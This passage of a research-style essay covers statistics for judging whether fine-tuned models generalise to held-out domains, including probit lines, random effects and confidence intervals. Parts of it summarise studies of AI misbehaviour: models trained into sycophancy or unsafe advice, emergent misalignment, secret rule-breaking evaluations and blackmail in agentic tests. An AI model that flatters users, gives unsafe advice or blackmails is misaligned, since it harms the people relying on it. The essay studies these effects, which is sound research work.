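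| Agentic evaluations, including secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks | None on average |

On the multiple-choice questions, training on stories about well-behaved AIs made the model appear better aligned, and training on stories about bad ones made it appear worse. A developer who saw only these results might have removed every story about a dangerous AI from the training data, but the chat and agentic results give no support for doing so. On one chat benchmark, the model trained on bad-AI documents behaved better than the one trained on good-AI documents.

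Even with the chat tests, a study that compared only the model with good-AI documents and the baseline without documents could have mistaken the results for successful transfer. The model with good-AI documents did substantially better than the baseline on two of those tests. But the model with bad-AI documents, which served as a matched control, also beat the baseline, so the moral of the stories can't explain most of the gain. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may make the topic more salient to the model.

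The distant chat tests seem unlikely to be too insensitive to detect a difference, since they showed gains over the baseline and scores on most of them rose during reinforcement learning. Insensitivity is harder to rule out for the agentic tests, where the direction of the results varied between evaluations. OpenAI describes only one run of each version, and the ordering of the tests by distance rests on the researchers' judgement because the tests differ in format, scoring and role.

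Factors other than distance can weaken an effect. OpenAI reports that the harm from the bad-AI documents tended to disappear during reasoning training. The result also concerns only one type of document. Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution reduced blackmail, so midtraining on other material can affect results on distant tests.

### A straight line between two domains

If the distance between domains doesn't predict how well a model transfers, the results of earlier models might. Suppose a team trains many models on the same domain and plots each as a point, with its score in the training domain on the horizontal axis and its score in a held-out domain on the vertical axis. In many cases the points lie close to a straight line once the team stretches both axes near 0 and 100 per cent. The team can then use the line to estimate a new model's held-out score from its score in the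 training domain.

The stretching is necessary because percentages run out of room. A model can't gain 20 points if it already scores 95 per cent. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and it converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into 1 and 97.7 per cent into 2, so going from 84 to 97.7 counts as the same step as going from 50 to 84. The relation is then

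$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{OOD}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{ID}}),$$

where *p*_ID and *p*_OOD are the rates in the training domain and the held-out domain. The intercept *a* fixes the held-out rate for a model at 50 per cent in the training domain. The slope *b* says how quickly the held-out rate rises as the training-domain rate does.

Miller and colleagues established this pattern for image classifiers in 2021. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested them on pairs of image collections. R² is the share of the variation in the (stretched) held-out scores that a fitted line accounts for. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and a later re-creation of it, R² was 0.997 across 1,060 models. For satellite photographs from later years, it was 0.984. When the researchers changed the settings, the length of training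 or the amount of data, a model's scores changed but stayed on the line.

In-distribution accuracy did not always predict accuracy on a new domain. Models that all scored about 95 per cent in distribution on images of breast tissue scored anywhere from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on images from a hospital that was absent from the training data. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the line relating the two accuracies was different for models pre-trained on ImageNet and models trained from scratch.

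### From accuracy to behaviour

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, applied the same method to the behaviour of fine-tuned language models. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about other subjects, such as cooking, cybersecurity and DIY repairs. Separately, they trained the models to be sycophantic about legal or medical questions and tested them on other subjects. They varied the learning rate (the size of each update) by a factor of a million, along with other settings, so that some models barely learned the behaviour and others showed it almost always.

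For each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main results, a single line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. This is surprising because the models come from different developers and one has a quite different architecture. For sycophancy, the lines were close to equality, so a model that flattered users about law did so about as often on other subjects. Unsafe advice usually spread less completely.

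When the share of unsafe answers ranges from almost none to almost all, a line can have a high R² across all the models and still miss individual models by a lot. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four, and used it to predict the fifth. On this test, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the line does no better than guessing the left-out model's own average every time, and a negative value means it does worse.

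The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. R² was negative in seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice and in none of the 40 for sycophancy. The typical error, though, was 10 percentage points for both behaviours. The lowest R², −6.81, came from OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where the error was 14 points. R² can fall that far when a model's held-out rates hardly vary, because guessing their average is then already very accurate.

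### One prediction

Suppose the uncertainty team has fine-tuned a dozen models on its medical, legal and financial questions, tested them on questions about cars, and fitted a line with *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.6. These values are invented, though the slope is close to those Mukherjee and colleagues found for unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs. The team now trains another model, which properly handles 84 per cent of new questions in the training domains. The probit of 84 per cent is 1, so the prediction for cars is −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, which converts back to 54 per cent.

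| Rate in the training domains | Probit | Prediction in probits | Predicted rate on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

With a typical error of 10 points, an actual score of 45 or 65 would be no surprise.

The table also shows why the gap between the two scores can mislead. The gap is 19 points for a model at 50 per cent and 30 points for a model at 84 per cent. Both models lie on the same line, so transfer has not changed, but a team that looked only at the gap might think the better model had learned something narrower. The line gives a fairer standard, by which a training recipe improves transfer if its models score higher on cars than the line predicts from their scores in the training domains.

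Most ordinary fine-tuning settings do not change the line relating unsafe advice in the training domain to unsafe advice in other domains. Mukherjee and colleagues found that stronger regularisation (methods that restrict how much fine-tuning changes a model) reduced unsafe advice in other domains mainly by making the model learn less of it in the training domain. Updating only some of the network's layers (its successive stages of computation) did change the line. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three.

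They checked this by pairing runs whose training-domain rates were within two points of each other. Across all pairs, the median difference in held-out rate between the two methods was about 2 points. Among pairs where both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, updating the last layers cut the held-out rate by a median of 28 points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

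These results cast some doubt on Schreiber and Goldstein's claim that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. If training for less time only moves a model to a lower point on the line, early stopping reduces the broad harm by giving up some performance on the narrow task. That fits what they found for reckless medical advice, where stopping early never worked. It fits less well with their results for insecure code, a domain that Mukherjee and colleagues did not test.

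### What the line cannot predict

The line applies to only one pair of domains. To find *a* and *b* for cars, the team has to test several models on cars. Using those values for gardening assumes that the two subjects behave alike, which a test on gardening would have to check. The method therefore saves work on later models, but it doesn't help with a domain that nobody has tested.

Even for a known pair of domains, predicting transfer requires the new model to resemble the old ones. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models. The grader also has to stay the same. Their main grader classified 25 per cent of one large set of responses as unsafe, compared with 4 per cent under stricter criteria from earlier work. The points still fell near a line under the stricter criteria,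 but the rates were far lower, so a team can't fit the line with one grader and use it with another.

The tests of unsafe advice also vary distance only by changing the subject of the advice, which is the easier change according to Askin and colleagues. A language model wrote the questions for four of the six subjects, so these probably have a similar style. The results don't show whether a linear relationship would hold between answering medical questions and acting as an agent, where the differences in OpenAI's study disappeared.

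### When better scores at home mean worse scores elsewhere

If models relied on shortcuts, those that relied on them most should score highest in the training domain and lowest where the shortcuts fail, which should often break the linear relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. Some researchers took the many benchmarks that show this relationship as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault, because in most of them the shortcuts still work after the change of domain, so relying on a shortcut doesn't lower a model's accuracy. They derive the conditions under which a test does expose shortcuts, and show that the linear relationship disappears when those conditions hold.

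Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the point with a model trained to spot collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital where most such patients have already been treated, but it will fail on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis. If researchers test only at hospitals of the first kind, their results will fall on a neat line and won't reveal this failure.

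The argument could also explain why the specialised methods Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested hardly beat ordinary training on new domains. If shortcuts don't hurt performance in the test domains, a method that avoids them can improve little on ordinary training. The benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues audited include the suite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built.

A line fitted to results on a whole test set can also hide failures within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025) searched standard test sets for groups of items on which models with higher training-domain accuracy did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the test set. A search for inverse relations will turn up a few by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain them all, because the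 groups were large and their items had something recognisable in common.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that label errors in the training data can also reverse the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They fine-tuned more than 400 image models on satellite photographs in which the region was a shortcut to the right label. With correct labels, the models that did better in distribution also did better out of distribution. They then corrupted each label with probability one half and trained models until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Among these models, those that did better in distribution did worse out of distribution. When training stopped short of fitting every label, the relation stayed positive but was weaker.

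Their explanation is that no correct rule can reproduce a wrong label, so the model has to fit it using irrelevant details of that item. Each wrong label adds more of these details to the rule. On new items from the same source, their effects mostly cancel out, but a change of domain can push many of them in the same direction. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its total score is above zero, and an item whose correct answer is "yes" scores 2. If the new domain lowers the contribution of each irrelevant detail by 0.05, a model that uses 10 of them still scores 1.5 and answers correctly, while a model that uses 100 scores −3 and answers wrongly.

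In one set of simulations, a larger training set with the same share of wrong labels raised accuracy in distribution but lowered it out of distribution, because the model had more wrong labels to fit.

A careful team would get far fewer than half its labels wrong, and these experiments used image classifiers and simple linear models, not language models. But fine-tuned language models memorise some of their training examples, and the uncertainty team's 2,700 responses surely include a few that express uncertainty about a settled question, so the team has reason to check the responses for mistakes before adding more.

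The objection about shortcuts is easier to test. The team can split its car questions into two sets and fit a separate line to each. In the first set, "What should I do?" appears with an unsettled case, as it does in training. In the second, it appears with a settled one. If the models that do best on medicine, law and finance do worst on the second set, they have learned to react to the phrase, even if a single line fits the results for all the car questions well.

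## What a small number of held-out domains can support

A good score on cars is little evidence of how the model will do on gardening, so the uncertainty team would naturally test it on gardening too, and then perhaps on cookery. Improvement in all three subjects would only weakly support the claim that the model has learned to admit uncertainty in general, and adding thousands more questions about the same subjects would barely strengthen that support.

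### Two sources of error

Let *g*_di be the gain on question *i* in domain *d*, meaning the model's score on that question after fine-tuning minus its score before. Then

$$g_{di} = \mu + b_d + e_{di}.$$

Here μ is the average gain over all the domains the team wants its claim to cover, and *b*_d is how far the gain in domain *d* lies above or below that average. The item noise *e*_di is everything peculiar to one question, including luck in how the model happened to answer it. If the team picks *k* domains at random and writes *n* questions for each, the average gain it measures has a variance of

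$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar g) = \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn},$$

where τ² is the variance between domains and σ² is the variance of the item noise. Only σ²/(*kn*) gets smaller as *n* grows. With a million questions per domain, the team would know its three gains almost exactly, but it would still have only three gains from which to judge how much domains differ.

The formula leaves out variation between training runs. This variation would move all three gains together, and the team can measure it only by retraining with other seeds.

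### Gains of 4, 10 and 16 points

Suppose the team writes 500 questions for each subject, and the model gains 4 points on cars, 10 on gardening and 16 on cookery. Its average score rises from about 50 per cent to about 60. If the team pools all 1,500 questions and ignores their subjects, the standard error of the gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1500} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1500}} \approx 0.018,$$

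or 1.8 points. The 95 per cent interval then runs from 6.5 to 13.5 points, which looks like solid evidence of a general improvement.

That interval is correct for new questions about cars, gardening and cookery. For a claim about other subjects, the team has only three observations: 4, 10 and 16. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation *s* is 6. With domains as the unit, the interval for the average gain is

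$$\bar g \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The multiplier *t* is 4.30 for three observations, compared with 1.96 for large samples, because three numbers give a very poor estimate of spread. The true standard deviation here could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 points. The interval for the average gain runs from −4.9 to 24.9, so the results are compatible with no average gain.

A prediction interval gives the range expected to contain the result for one new domain. It has to allow for the error in the average and also for the new domain's own deviation from it:

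$$\bar g \pm t_{k-1}\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}.$$

Here that range is −19.8 to 39.8. On a fourth subject, the model could do much worse or much better than before fine-tuning, and the team can't tell from the three results which to expect.

The three gains have a variance of 36. Item noise alone gives each gain a standard error of about 3.1 points, or a variance of about 10, which leaves about 26 for τ², the variance in true gains between domains. If that estimate is right, the team can use it to work out roughly how precise other designs would be and where extra effort would help.

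| Design | Questions in all | Typical margin of error for the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 domains of 500 | 1,500 | ±14.9 |
| 3 domains of 5,000 | 15,000 | ±13.0 |
| 10 domains of 150 | 1,500 | ±5.5 |
| 30 domains of 50 | 1,500 | ±4.2 |

Writing ten times as many questions about the same three subjects narrows the interval by about an eighth, while spreading the original 1,500 questions over ten subjects narrows it by almost two-thirds. But each new subject requires someone who can recognize a good answer, and finding ten such people may be harder than writing another 13,500 questions.

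### Two domains, ten domains and one

The number of domains matters so much partly because the multiplier depends on it. If the mean gain stays at 10 and the standard deviation at 6, the intervals change as follows.

| Domains | 95% interval for the average gain | 95% prediction interval for a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −43.9 to 63.9 | −83.4 to 103.4 |
| 3 | −4.9 to 24.9 | −19.8 to 39.8 |
| 10 | 5.7 to 14.3 | −4.2 to 24.2 |
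| 30 | 7.8 to 12.2 | −2.5 to 22.5 |

With two domains, the multiplier is 12.7, which makes the results useless for this purpose. For a model that starts at 50 per cent, the prediction interval covers every possible result, because the score can't rise or fall by more than 50 points.

With ten domains, the average gain is clearly above zero, but a new domain could still show a loss. Testing more domains would not remove that possibility. It would shrink the interval for the average towards a single value, but the prediction interval for a new domain would approach 10 plus or minus about 12, because it reflects how much the gain really differs between domains.

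A single domain gives no estimate of how much gains vary between domains. The sample variance is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of domains, so with one domain it is zero divided by zero. The team may know that the gain on gardening is 10 points, give or take 6, but it can't tell from this result whether gains vary by 1 point between domains or by 30. It could use an estimate from earlier studies of similar training, but its conclusion would then depend on how similar that training was.

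All these intervals also assume that gains follow a normal distribution across domains, which nobody can check with three of them.

### Counting passes

Teams often care less about the average gain than about whether the model passes some standard in every domain. Suppose a share *f* of all domains would fail. The probability that *k* random domains all pass is then (1 − *f*)^*k*. To find the largest *f* that the results don't rule out at the 95 per cent level, we set this probability to 5 per cent and solve:

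$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Domains tested, all passing | Upper bound on the share that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A model that passes in all three held-out domains could therefore still fail in most others. A model that fails in half of all domains would pass in three randomly chosen ones one time in eight. With ten held-out domains, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 26 to 39 per cent.

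The bound treats each pass as certain, but some may not be. If passing means a true gain above zero, the 4-point gain on cars is a doubtful pass, because the margin of error with 500 questions is about 6 points. With 5,000 questions the margin would be about 2 points, so extra questions do help show whether the model improved in a particular domain.

### A fallacy from psychology

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the underlying mistake in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well on average. One researcher tests a group of people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. A second researcher uses different words and finds that people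 spell the verbs significantly better.

Each result would hold up with new participants, as long as they got the same words, because it comes from which words the researcher happened to pick. Testing more people on those words only makes the researcher more confident in a false conclusion. In a held-out test, the questions correspond to the participants and the domains to the words.

On his Stanford web page, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark summarises the 1973 paper's argument that researchers sampled both people and words but used statistics that allowed only for the sampling of people. He writes that the resulting claims were "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to measure how often statistical tests would find an effect that didn't exist. In extreme cases,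 tests that allowed for only one kind of sampling did so at least ten times as often as they should.

The uncertainty team's test would have the same problem. Suppose the true average gain over all subjects is zero, and gains vary between subjects as much as estimated above. With three random subjects of 500 questions each, the pooled analysis would give a significant result about 31 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. With 5,000 questions each, the rate would rise to about 71 per cent, because the extra questions narrow the pooled interval but don't make the three subjects any more typical.

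Forster and Dickinson found that tests allowing for both kinds of sampling were very conservative when some of the variation was small. A team that tests three domains and treats each as one observation will often miss a real improvement, so an interval that includes zero is not evidence that nothing transferred.

The same fallacy occurs outside the study of language. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out that brain-imaging studies show people a sample of faces or words but don't model how responses vary from one face or word to another. Strictly speaking, the studies' conclusions apply only to those faces or words.

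### Fixed and random effects

Tal Yarkoni broadened the argument in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). Psychologists routinely allow for differences between people, but few do so for the stimuli, tasks and research sites they also want to generalise over.

Yarkoni defines fixed and random effects by what a repeat of the study may change. A fixed effect has to stay the same for the repeat to test the same claim. A random effect could differ without changing the question, because the researcher treats the tested values as a sample from a larger population. Whether domains are fixed or random therefore depends on the claim. A company that will use the model only for cars, gardening and cookery can treat them as fixed, so 6.5 to 13.5 is the right interval for its purpose. To make a claim about plumbing as well, the company has to treat the domain as random.

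Intervals can be too narrow when the analysis doesn't match the claim, as a simulation by Yarkoni shows. He generated 20 experiments on the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour. Each experiment had 20 new participants and 200 trials per participant, and the true effect was the same throughout. An analysis that treated all trials as interchangeable gave intervals so narrow that most of the other experiments' estimates fell well outside any one experiment's interval. When the analysis allowed for differences between people, the intervals were wide enough.

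Yarkoni's corrected model gives each person their own overall speed and their own size of Stroop effect. A study of held-out domains likewise needs to let both difficulty and the gain from fine-tuning vary between domains. Subtracting the score before fine-tuning from the score afterwards largely removes the differences in difficulty, but not the differences in gain. A statistical model that allows only for differences in difficulty will still give intervals that are too narrow for a claim about new domains.

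Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats questions and subjects as random effects when comparing six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. But the analysis assigns each subject a single difficulty shared by all six models, which adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of a comparison between two of them. The resulting error bars therefore cover new questions in the same 14 subjects. To cover a new subject, the analysis would need another term for how much the difference between two models varies from subject to subject. Mandujano Reyes also recommends publishing the estimated variances for clusters and for questions. Doing the same in a transfer study would show readers how much domains differ.

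### Error bars in language-model evaluation

Evaluations often use only a few domains. PACS has four kinds of picture, Anthropic's main test of agentic misalignment has three scenarios, and Chu and colleagues compared SFT with RL on two tasks. Leave-one-domain-out testing on PACS gives four results, but their training sets overlap, so the formulas above would make them look more precise than they are.

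Error bars on evaluations usually reflect only the number of questions. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, they are not independent, and Miller recommends clustered standard errors. To calculate one, we subtract the average score on the whole test from the score on each question, then add up these differences within each cluster. If *R*_c is the total for cluster *c* and the test has *N* questions, the clustered error is very nearly

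$$SE \approx \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c R_c^2}.$$

The clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one if the questions in a cluster are unrelated, because their differences largely cancel. If a model tends to get them right or wrong together, the differences add up and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. Clustering made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test, where the errors were 0.51 and 0.46.

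The choice of cluster determines what the error bar covers. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Miller clusters the translations of each problem, which raises the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. This clustering is right for a claim about new problems in the same languages. For a claim about a new language, the clusters would have to be languages, and there are only ten.

The clustered formula also needs a reasonable number of clusters. Miller's examples have between 250 and 1,045. For the three subjects in the uncertainty study, the formula would give a standard error of 2.8 points and, with the usual multiplier of 1.96, an interval from 4.5 to 15.5. The correct interval for three observations runs from −4.9 to 24.9.

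Miller also recommends subtracting scores question by question when two models answer the same test, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. If the team's scores before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.5, the pooled interval would narrow from 6.5–13.5 to about 7.5–12.5. Pairing the scores this way removes only item noise. The gains on the three subjects would still be 4, 10 and 16, so the interval with domains as the unit wouldn't change.

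In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) measured how much scores vary between domains, using languages as the domains. They gave four language models the same reading questions in several languages and collected five answers per question. Within a language, a model's score would typically vary by 0.7 to 1.5 points if they repeated the test with new answers and a new sample of questions. Between languages, the standard deviation was 5 to 12 points.

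Those figures are scores, and gains could vary less across languages, because a hard language is hard both before and after training. But differences between models also varied widely. Two of the models, Clarus-7B and TowerInstruct-7B, differed by 8.8 points in Arabic and 20.4 in Hindi. In German the gap was 6.4 points in the opposite direction, so anyone who compared them only in German would have picked the wrong model for Hindi.

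A model's accuracy can depend on details that no one would think of as a domain. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to count how often a word appeared in a list, running 500 trials for each version of the task. With lists of 20 items containing "mango" and "peach", it was right 48.2 per cent of the time. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76.2 per cent. With the original wording but "airedale" and "aspidistra" in place of the fruit, accuracy was 29.6 per cent.

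The usual margin of error for 500 trials at that accuracy is about 4 points. Ball and colleagues call such a margin a lower bound because it accounts for the sampling of lists but not for the choice of wording or of words to count. Much newer models may be less sensitive to changes in these choices. The uncertainty team's car questions all come from the same writers, so even a claim about "car repair" assumes that questions from other writers would give similar results.

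### Ten datasets, two kinds of claim

In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) keep the two kinds of claim apart throughout. They compared ways of sorting social-media posts into joy, sadness, anger and fear, using ten datasets in five languages with 12,633 test posts in total. They say a result holds "on our datasets" if the average over them is statistically significant. They call it "generalisable to new datasets" only if it is also significant in a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the datasets as a sample from a larger population and allows for their different sizes.

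One comparison tested Jev, a commercial system not trained on these datasets, against a small model fine-tuned on each dataset's own training posts. Jev's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the four emotions equal weight, was on average 0.9 points lower than the small model's, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of −4.5 to 1.0. Treating datasets as a random effect widened that interval to −7.4 to 5.2. The prediction interval for a new dataset was −22 to 20, so either system could score much higher than the other.

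Jev also beat XLM-EMO, another small model, by 8.3 points across eight datasets when XLM-EMO had been fine-tuned on a different dataset from the one tested. The interval based on the posts was 6.3 to 10.2, but the advantage was not significant under the random-effects analysis, and the prediction interval ran from −13 to 29. Piccolo and colleagues therefore claim this advantage only for the datasets they tested.

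Their second label still describes an average. Jev's 15.5-point advantage over the other small model, tabularisai, counts as generalisable to new datasets, but its prediction interval runs from −1 to 32 points. We should expect Jev to outperform tabularisai on most new datasets of this kind, though a small loss on one wouldn't contradict the result.

How a team averages its results can also change the conclusion. Piccolo and colleagues gave each dataset equal weight. When they instead weighted datasets by number of posts, the models fine-tuned on the test dataset scored 1.3 to 2.2 points higher than the best untrained systems, and the intervals excluded zero. Pooling all test items has the same effect, so the largest domain can dominate a result that a team describes as an average over domains.

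They also tested transfer directly by fine-tuning tabularisai on one dataset, testing it on the others, and comparing it with the version without that fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the score by an average of 2.8 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 4.0 when the posts are treated as the observations. But the change on individual datasets ranged from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 11.6. If we instead treat the ten changes as the observations and apply the formulas above, the interval for the average is −0.5 to 6.1 and the prediction interval is −8.0 to 13.7. So fine-tuning on one emotion dataset helped on average across these ten, but the evidence that it would help on an eleventh is weak. For XLM-EMO, the same procedure lowered the average score by 2.0 points.

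### When the team picks its own domains

These formulas assume that the domains are a random sample, but they rarely are. Teams pick subjects that they know or that already have a good test. In the blog *Technology and language*, Grieve-Smith warns that there can be no statistical significance without a representative sample. On this view, even the interval from −4.9 to 24.9 is more precise than the data justify.

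Hand-picking subjects can easily make a result look better than it is. Suppose the team tests cars, motorcycles and lawnmowers, with 10,000 questions on each, and finds gains of 9, 10 and 11 points. The prediction interval is 5 to 15 points, which suggests that the model will improve on almost any subject. But the three subjects all concern small engines, so their results are weak evidence of how much gains vary across subjects in general. If the team instead picks subjects that are as different as possible, the gains may vary more than they would in a random sample, which would make the interval too wide.

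More fundamentally, nobody knows what a random sample of domains would be. *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a reply to Yarkoni, argues that it is impossible to define the set of all ways to measure a psychological concept, so researchers can't sample from it. Domains have the same problem. Medicine could count as one domain or as forty specialities, and that choice changes the share of domains in which a model fails. This is a good reason not to treat the 63 per cent bound as a fact about the world. The calculation is still a useful warning, because three passes would prove little even if we could sample domains at random.

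The reply contrasts Yarkoni's approach with two established ones. One of these, falsificationism, suggests a different use for a few domains. Researchers state a general claim and then look for the cases most likely to prove it wrong. For that purpose, they should choose domains that are unlike each other and unlike the training data.

Suppose the uncertainty team's model has merely learned to hedge whenever it reads "What should I do?", and this shortcut works in 80 per cent of subjects. The model would then pass in all three of three randomly chosen subjects about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). The team could instead write questions about cars that have settled answers but end with "What should I do?" If a model relying on the shortcut had a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, a pass would be about ten times as strong as evidence against the shortcut as passes in three random subjects.

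Other tests can target other explanations. If the model might be hedging only on subjects where professionals fear lawsuits, the team can test it on gardening. If short questions might be triggering the hedging, the team can test it with a long repair manual. Three well-chosen domains can thus rule out three specific alternatives.

This argument seems right, and it explains why a small study can be informative even when its intervals are very wide. But it works only for alternatives the team has thought of. It also doesn't estimate the average gain or how often the model will fail, which someone deciding whether to use the model on a new subject usually wants to know. A team can combine chosen tests with random ones. If it has room for ten domains, it could use three to try to disprove its claim and sample the other seven from a list someone else wrote.

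*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) goes further, arguing that generality comes from a theory of what different settings have in common, and that observing more settings can't supply one. It also warns that past results are a poor guide in psychology because people behave differently once they know more. Results from fine-tuned models have a similar weakness because the next version may start from different training data.

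A good theory would help the uncertainty team more than another seven subjects would. If the team knew that the model checks whether the question contains the facts it needs, they could predict that the model would succeed wherever that check is possible. But researchers don't yet have a reliable theory, and they would still have to test one on subjects where it might fail.

### When one domain is enough

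Yarkoni opens with a joke about three scientists on a train who see a black sheep in a Scottish field. The astronomer concludes that Scottish sheep are black. The physicist says that some Scottish sheep are black. The mathematician says only that Scotland has at least one field containing at least one sheep with at least one black side.

A claim that something exists needs much less evidence than a claim about what is usual. Grieve-Smith likewise notes that existential and universal claims have different standards. To show that fine-tuning on medicine, law and finance can change answers about another subject, the team needs only one subject where it does, whether or not that subject is typical.

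With domains as the unit of analysis, the three invented gains don't establish that the average gain is above zero. They do show that transfer happens in at least one domain, because the 16-point gain on cookery is about five standard errors above zero, which is far too large to be due to chance in the selection of questions.

One domain is enough only if the team has a matched control and several training runs, and reports how many domains it tried. If fine-tuning had no effect anywhere and the team ran independent tests on 20 domains at the 5 per cent level, it would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The cookery result would easily remain significant after a correction for three attempts.

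One domain can also refute a universal claim. If the model clearly doesn't improve on cars, the improvement doesn't extend to every subject, no matter how many others it does improve on. The 4-point gain isn't a clear failure, because with a margin of 6 points it is compatible with a true gain of 10. More questions about cars would help, as they would for any claim about a particular domain.

The wording of a claim should therefore follow from the evidence behind it. The table uses the uncertainty team's example.

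| Evidence | A claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A clear gain in one domain, with a matched control and several training runs | Training on medicine, law and finance can improve answers about cookery |
| Three domains, with all questions pooled | The average gain on cars, gardening and cookery was 10 points (6.5 to 13.5) |
| Clear passes in three domains out of three | The model improved in all three subjects tested |
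| Passes in three domains, each chosen to defeat another explanation | The gain does not depend on a set phrase, fear of lawsuits or short questions |
| Ten roughly random domains, with a mean gain of 10 and a standard deviation of 6 | The model improves on average across subjects like these, but could lose 4 points or gain 24 on a new one |
| Clear passes in 59 random domains out of 59 | The model would probably pass in at least 95 per cent of such subjects |
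| A clear failure in one domain | The improvement does not extend to every subject |

Passing on held-out domains, however many, doesn't show that a model improves in every domain. With only three domains, the team should name them and report the gains of 4, 10 and 16 separately. Someone who wants to use the model for plumbing needs to know how much the results varied, which the average of 10 doesn't show.
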